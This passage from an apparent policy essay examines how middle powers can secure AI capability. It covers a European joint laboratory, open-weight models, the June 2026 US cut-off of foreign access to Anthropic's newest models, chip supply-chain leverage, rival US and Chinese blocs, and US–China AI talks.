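That allowance equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips were H100s, it would cover one 10^26-operation training run a year and leave 30 million chip-hours for experiments. Renting them would cost $200–300 million a year, about 1 per cent of what Anthropic seems to spend on compute for research and training.

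EFAI will have roughly half a billion dollars a year, including the computing time. Its seven founding countries could afford far more. Anthropic spends $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, which is 0.3 per cent of their combined GDP of about $13.6 trillion. The seven governments have chosen to build a research laboratory, and they would need a budget many times larger to compete with the leading companies.

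The choice may be sensible, because EFAI is meant to look for new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, instead of copying today's leaders. If it found a much better method, Europe might catch up without matching American spending. But EFAI plans to do its research openly, so American and Chinese companies could adopt a successful method at once and run it on far more chips, as they did with the transformer. Europe would gain a lasting lead only if the method needed little compute, or if EFAI's researchers knew things about it that they couldn't easily write down. Japan's Fifth Generation project also shows the risk of spending public money on an unusual design.

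Settling who would make decisions is as hard as settling who would pay. EFAI has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Somebody must also decide which projects get the chips, whether to publish a model that could help hackers, and which country's companies can use the results first. At CERN, each member state has one vote and pays roughly according to its income. That works partly because the members don't expect to sell discoveries in physics. A laboratory with a valuable model would have to divide the profits, and its private funders would want a share.

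Britain, the European country with the most experience of frontier research, isn't among EFAI's seven founders. A wider group might add South Korea's memory makers, Japan's capital and Canada's researchers, though each new member would slow decisions. The Bennett School (2026) favours small groups of countries that cooperate on particular problems, and calls national self-sufficiency a fiction.

European states have shown that they can share a supercomputer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* that the EU's supercomputing body and six countries are paying for LUMI-AI, a €388 million computer in Finland. Bull, a French state-owned company, will build it with American chips from AMD. A joint laboratory would be harder to share, because the states would have to agree on what to build, whereas they can simply divide up a supercomputer's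 time.

It also has to agree quickly. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first ran it in 2008, but the delay did no harm because the laws of physics didn't change in the meantime. EFAI expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027. If it then took a year to hire people and test methods, and six months to train a model, its first large model would appear in late 2028. If EFAI were designed to match the best models of December 2026, it would be two years late. To match the best models at the time of its release, it would have to plan for the budgets of 2028. If Anthropic's spending only doubled each year, that would mean about $160 billion a year, or 1.2 per cent of the founders' GDP.

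Building on an existing company would be faster. Mistral already has a team, data centres and a competitive model, and a few billion euros a year would let it run many more experiments. The other countries might object to giving their money to a French company, much as each partner in Unidata protected its own computers. So far Mistral's main joint effort is commercial. *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other European companies agreed in December to speed up their work on AI.

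### Staying a few months behind

A government could also run the best open-weight model available instead of developing its own. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones and free to download. The government would still need chips to run the model and engineers to adapt and test it, but not a frontier company's research budget.

A slightly older model is good enough for most public services, such as processing tax forms. Skill in the local language may matter more than general ability, so an older model that handles Tamil or Polish well could be more useful than a new one that handles them badly.

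Cyber defence is harder. A defender with the newest open model is roughly even with criminals, who mostly use the same open models or rented access, but starts months behind a state that has a stronger unreleased model. A country would also lose out if the best models did most of the world's research, since rivals might patent results before a laboratory in Seoul that was four months behind could reach them.

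The strategy depends on someone continuing to publish the weights of good models. Al Majalla cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced models. If China stopped publishing weights, American open models would be a poor substitute on current evidence. In Mistral's coding comparison, Beam, a model from the American company Reflection AI, scored 2.9 per cent, while Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent.

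The best argument for supporting a developer like Mistral, even if it never reaches the frontier, is that other developers might stop releasing models for download. A country that had only downloaded models would then be stuck with the last release, while one with a few thousand chips and several hundred experienced people could keep improving it and offer the result to others. That country would probably still lose ground to the leaders, but more slowly. Such a team takes years to assemble, so a government that waited until the releases stopped would be too late.

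## Supply-chain leverage, access and rival blocs

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever other governments do. But countries that want the best models still rent them from American companies, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could end that access.

### The June 2026 restrictions

At the start of June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. It had withheld the model from the general public because of its hacking ability. The partners had access for less than two weeks, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026).

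At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the public days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

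The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. After watching a demonstration, the company concluded that the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

Anthropic had a stake in that conclusion, but at least one outside expert agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that if Washington wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

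Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to about twenty customers the administration had approved. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order under which developers could let the government vet new models for up to 30 days before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that participation was supposed to be voluntary.

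The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had worked with officials on stronger safeguards and added a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to write attacks (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The government later removed the limits on OpenAI's model too.

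### What the episode showed about dependence

A company in Toronto that had built a product on Fable got no warning and had nobody to appeal to. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, writes that the decision shocked the technology industry. The order covered users from allies such as Britain and Japan as fully as Chinese users. Running the model in a data centre outside the United States would not have avoided the ban, because it applied to people by nationality, wherever they were.

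Foreign customers lost the newest models for nearly three weeks, but they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which limited the loss. The difference in capability is small for a bank's customer-service assistant, but it was probably much larger for the institutions in fifteen countries that had just received Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws.

The episode is much stronger evidence that the United States can cut off its allies' access in an evening than that it will use access to extract concessions. The evidence for the latter is weak because officials seem to have been worried about hackers, and there is no sign that they asked other governments for anything in return.

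The next cut-off might be easier to sustain. In June, American customers also lost access to the models, which gave them and Anthropic good reason to press for a quick end. If developers learn to verify their customers' nationality, a future order could leave Americans unaffected, and the foreigners who lost access would have few American voters on their side.

### Refusing to supply

Some states that depend on American models also make things that American AI companies can't do without. A stage of the supply chain is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that they can cut off everyone who depends on them. Winter-Levy and colleagues think holding a chokepoint is valuable in almost any future, and most valuable in futures where AI threatens middle powers most.

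A refusal to supply would not switch off the chips already in American data centres. The harm would come from lost growth. Suppose the stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales of new AI compute have grown since 2024. A country that received no new chips for *t* years would then have only

1 / 2.5^t

of the compute it would otherwise have had. That is 80 per cent after three months, 63 per cent after six months and 40 per cent after a year. A short stoppage would be an annoyance, while a stoppage of a year would set the United States back badly.

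How soon chip supplies would stop depends on where a supplier is in the production process. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on how long each stage takes.

| State and product | What a refusal would do | Delay before fewer AI chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: lithography machines | Chipmakers could not expand or move to finer processes | A year or more |
| Netherlands: parts and service for those machines | Existing machines would gradually break down | Several months |
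| Taiwan: fabrication and packaging | Most of Nvidia's production would stop | Weeks |
| South Korea: high-bandwidth memory | Only Micron could still supply Nvidia in volume | One to three months |
| Japan: light-sensitive coatings and other materials | Leading chip factories would run short and then stop | Three to six months |

Every one of these threats would be expensive to carry out.

The Dutch company ASML sells its most advanced machines to chipmakers, not AI companies, so a Dutch export ban aimed at American AI would first hurt TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States could retaliate at once, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. So far, it has mostly been the United States using leverage over the Netherlands. The Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, largely because Washington asked it to.

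The Dutch have also learned how quickly a rival can retaliate. In September 2025 their government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. Within days, Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factories in China, and carmakers soon warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

**Taiwan.** A Taiwanese refusal would do the most damage soonest, but it is the least credible of the four. North American customers provide roughly three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Taiwan has been cautious even with a much weaker country. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa over the status of its office there, and suspended them two days later.

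Taiwan makes nearly all of the United States' AI chips, which gives the United States a strong reason to protect it. Taiwan benefits from this dependence without having to invoke it, and gains more than it could from any threat. That protection may weaken as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona.

If South Korea withheld memory chips, AI chip production would soon suffer, because factories attach memory near the end of the process. But chips account for about a quarter of South Korea's exports, its memory factories run partly on American tools, and some 28,500 American troops help defend it. A refusal would also send customers to Micron, an American company that would expand to serve them. Samsung has spent years trying to win more of Nvidia's orders, so it would be especially unlikely to support an embargo.

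**Japan.** Japanese companies make about 90 per cent of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lets a lithography machine print a pattern on silicon. Photoresist expires within months, so factories can't stockpile much of it. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film used in advanced processor packages.

The best test of this kind of leverage is Japan's attempt to use it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three materials that South Korea's chip and display makers needed, including photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, a gas used for etching. South Korean factories kept running. Japan still granted some licences, Samsung found photoresist in Belgium, and the South Korean government paid local companies to make what they had been importing. Japanese suppliers of hydrogen fluoride lost business that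 they never fully recovered. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after the two governments had improved relations for other reasons.

A threat therefore works best before anyone carries it out, since customers start looking for substitutes as soon as they believe it. It also works better for modest demands. A South Korean government could plausibly ask that its agencies get new models on the same day as American agencies, but it couldn't expect Washington to hand over the weights of Mythos in return for memory chips.

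The four suppliers would have much more leverage if they acted together. If TSMC stopped production, no American company could replace it, and if the Dutch also stopped servicing lithography machines, no other country could replace TSMC either. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers can gain influence through partnerships that combine different strengths. But all four suppliers rely on the United States for their security. A joint threat would require each to risk that security for the others, and any of them could make a separate deal.

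None of these suppliers has much left to threaten China with, because they already refuse to sell it their best AI-related products. The Netherlands could stop servicing older chipmaking machines in China, and Japan could stop selling materials there, but Washington has been urging them to tighten their restrictions anyway.

If AI starts to improve itself as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects, a ban on new lithography machines could take effect too late to matter to the leader. Suppliers of memory, fabrication and service would still have some leverage, provided they used it early.

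### Carnegie's four scenarios

Whether a middle power should spend money on leverage at all depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios from two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

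In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring large gains, developers find ways to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The American lead over China grows rapidly. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, especially once their military uses go far beyond what Mythos can do. Allied governments might get special access for their agencies, but the public would not. A country's best strategy is to hold part of the supply chain that the frontier companies need, or to make the United States depend on it in some other way.

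In Tiered Access, the premium on access to the best models is large but progress is slow, so a country that loses access for six months falls less far behind than it would in a faster scenario. Governments have time to negotiate, so it makes sense to meet Washington's security conditions and obtain a good place in the queue. They also have time for slow projects, so a joint laboratory that needs three years to produce its first large model would make more sense here than in any of the faster scenarios.

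In Transform or Die, nearly everyone can get good models, but those models improve so fast that industries have to reorganise every year or two. A South Korean shipbuilder would have far more to fear from a Chinese competitor automating first than from the US cutting off access to its models. Governments would do best to help companies and public services change quickly, buy enough chips to run the models, and strengthen their cyber defences, because criminals would have good models too.

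In Adopt for Advantage, the gentlest of the four scenarios, AI is cheap, widely available and fairly predictable, like electric motors once factories had learned to use them. Countries would then gain more from training engineers and removing obstacles to AI's use than from building models, much as Ding argues about earlier general-purpose technologies. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think this is the race that middle powers can lead, but they mean adopting frontier systems, which a government can do only while it has access to them.

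Speed and premium are linked, as Winter-Levy and colleagues point out. If progress comes mainly from enormous amounts of compute, it will probably both be fast and favour the leader. This makes Chokepoint World more likely than if the two variables were independent.

Late 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any one scenario. Progress is fast. The premium is small for most office work, but it was large in hacking for several months after Mythos appeared. A health ministry and a cyber command in the same country may therefore face different scenarios and need different policies.

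Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to choose strategies that work in several scenarios, gather information, and insure themselves against the worst outcomes. They also warn against waiting until the future is clear. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China in electric vehicles in the 2010s, well before either investment was sure to succeed. Many governments have yet to make any serious move.

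### Buying guaranteed access

Forethought suggests several ways a country that controls no chokepoint could make itself hard to cut off. The country could host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for a promise of access, use AI so widely that the companies would lose a lot of money by leaving, or buy large stakes in them once they go public.

The prize would be large, since most of the factories, workers and natural resources that AI makes more productive are outside the United States.

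The June order shows a gap in this plan, because Anthropic can keep its promises only if the US government allows it. In June it had to switch its models off within hours, regardless of what it had agreed with customers. A host country could in theory seize the data centre and keep running the model, but it could do that only once and would get no more chips. Heavy use also makes each side more dependent on the other. If half of Canada's civil service ran on Claude, Anthropic would have more to lose from a cut-off, though Canada would still have far more to lose than Anthropic.

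Data centres and investments still give American companies a reason to lobby for their foreign partners. That lobbying may be enough to preserve the partners' access in a trade dispute, but probably not if officials came to see the best models as weapons. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that if the two powers expect the race to end in a military advantage, they will guard their systems closely and limit what third countries can get.

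*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* extends the dominance doctrine to middle powers. It assumes that the leader's advantage will keep growing and that access to AI capabilities will overwhelmingly determine how states fare. If both assumptions hold, no amount of hosting or investment would protect a middle power for long. Both are open to the objections that Davidson and his critics raised about diffusion, trade and nuclear weapons.

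### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both powers have begun to organise their partners. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Its members agree to cooperate on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries they don't trust. Their declaration doesn't name China, but China is its target. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and India joined early in 2026.

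China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and held a signing ceremony in Shanghai in summer 2026. The organization has 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) compares what the US and Chinese blocs offer.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
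| Main purpose | Secure supply chains for AI | Cooperation on AI and its rules |
| What members hope to gain | Technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs, a place in the supply chain | A say in regional and global standards |
| Technology on offer | The most advanced chips and models | Cheaper, open-weight models |
| Attitude to the other group | Members should not take a serious part in it | Open to all, according to Beijing |

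Neither group guarantees its members access to anything. The June order applied to citizens of Japan and Britain, although both countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration six months earlier. Founding members of the Chinese organisation have no promise that Moonshot or Alibaba will keep publishing model weights.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed up to Pax Silica in Washington in June 2026 and helped found the Chinese organisation in Shanghai three weeks later. The country can offer each side plentiful critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. Its government has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to local officials. The $10 billion is a ceiling on future spending, while the $2.8 billion has already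 been invested, so the figures don't show that America has become the larger partner.

Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now affiliated with Harvard, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" and called the country's position very precarious. The State Department has warned that members can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence".

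The word "substantively" gives Washington some discretion to tolerate a member that attends meetings in Shanghai but object to one that lets Huawei build its national data centres. If it expelled Kazakhstan, the United States would also lose access to minerals that Pax Silica exists to secure. But the warning probably matters to governments that have not joined yet, which now know that membership of both groups may not last.

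Kyle Chan thinks the two powers talk so differently because Washington already has a strong network of allies and can be selective, while Beijing has to win countries over. This gives influence to the countries both sides want, which he calls "swing countries". Indonesia, which has resources of its own, is one of them.

Some countries can also buy AI from sellers outside the US and China. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how India and the Gulf states, as well as China, are offering AI technology to poorer countries. A ministry in Kenya might get better terms by inviting bids from Abu Dhabi and Bangalore. It would still depend on Washington, because Emirati and Indian data centres run mostly on American chips and both the UAE and India belong to Pax Silica.

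Choosing a side still makes sense for some states. Chatham House says alignment gives a country advanced technology quickly and saves it the cost of building its own or managing several suppliers. In exchange, the country may have to accept its patron's standards and values, and it has little protection if the patron's priorities change. A small country with a dangerous neighbour may reasonably accept those terms, but Germany and India have less reason to because they have bigger markets and more to sell.

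### How far Chinese open-weight models have spread

Chinese models have spread most widely where no government agreement was needed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, reported in late 2025 that Chinese open models had handled an average of 13 per cent of its weekly traffic over the previous year, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. A year earlier the share had been close to 1 per cent.

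Neither number measures market share. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, because one company may download it once and run it millions of times, while automated systems may download it thousands of times without ever running it. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare options, and its figures exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, both sources suggest that Chinese models went from marginal to common in little more than a year.

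American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. In their report, the chairmen say companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. They call using the models a security risk, warn that replacing them later could take years, and recommend barring them from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

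This spread limits what an American cut-off can achieve. In June a foreign company that lost Fable could move some of its work to a Chinese model within days, and Moonshot announced the much stronger Kimi K3 only two weeks after the controls ended. This is the basis of Stamos's complaint. When Washington withholds a model for which China offers a close substitute, it gives customers a reason to leave and gains little security.

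Widespread downloads of its models give China only limited control over the companies that use them. It can't switch off a model that runs on someone else's machines, and using one doesn't make DoorDash part of a Chinese bloc. China's influence would come from future releases, because a company that has built its tools around Qwen or Kimi will want the new version, and Beijing could decide who gets it.

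If Congress follows the chairmen's advice, Washington may ask its Pax Silica partners to adopt similar bans. That would put much more pressure on countries that hedge than the State Department's warning does, because removing Chinese models from thousands of companies would take far longer than sending a letter to leave a diplomatic organisation. Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo would be the obvious replacements, so a ban might increase Mistral's sales more than any European subsidy has.

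### Talks between Washington and Beijing

While they compete for partners, the two governments have also started to talk to each other about AI. In September 2026 Washington announced a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this.

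Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit. The leaders of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not take part. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman judged that "nothing of significance was agreed" but still found the meeting chilling. He argues that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

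A real agreement to slow AI development looks unlikely soon, but not impossible. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with the pace of AI. Chinese officials have pushed back against calls for a slowdown. But Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written with Matt Sheehan, finds that China's technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical of the idea but don't reject it. Any agreement would affect third countries, whether or not they had been consulted.

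A pause by the US and China might give other countries time to catch up. Suppose American and Chinese developers stopped improving their best models for a year, while a country with 1 per cent of the world's compute kept going. By the earlier formula, that country would start about 19 months behind. If chips and methods kept improving at their usual rates, it would finish the year about 7 months behind. But methods would improve more slowly, because most new ones come from the leaders. If they improved only threefold that year instead of sixfold, the country would finish about 10 months behind, which is still a large gain.

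If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, they would probably try to make the limit apply to everyone. Neither would want to hold back its own companies so that a French or Emirati one could catch up, and a limit meant to prevent dangerous AI would fail if a third country could build it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together during the Cold War. Under the treaty, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and all others were to forgo them. In return, the others got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries signed, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

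An AI treaty of this kind could limit the compute that anyone outside the two leading countries may use for a training run. Washington could enforce it by attaching conditions to chip sales, and the House chairmen's worries about open-weight models suggest that some in Washington would also want limits on publishing weights. Losing new releases would hurt a country that relies on downloaded models more than a limit on training runs it couldn't afford anyway.

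Middle powers would have more bargaining power over such a treaty than they have over access to a particular model. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist and where they are, and TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML have the best records. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for opening those records. Unlike an embargo, this would do them little harm and would help Washington rather than threaten it.

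Swing countries have more to fear from good relations between the two powers than from rivalry. Kazakhstan, for example, can attract investment from both sides because each worries about losing the country to the other. If Washington and Beijing settled their main differences over AI, each would have less reason to invest in Kazakhstan to keep it on good terms.
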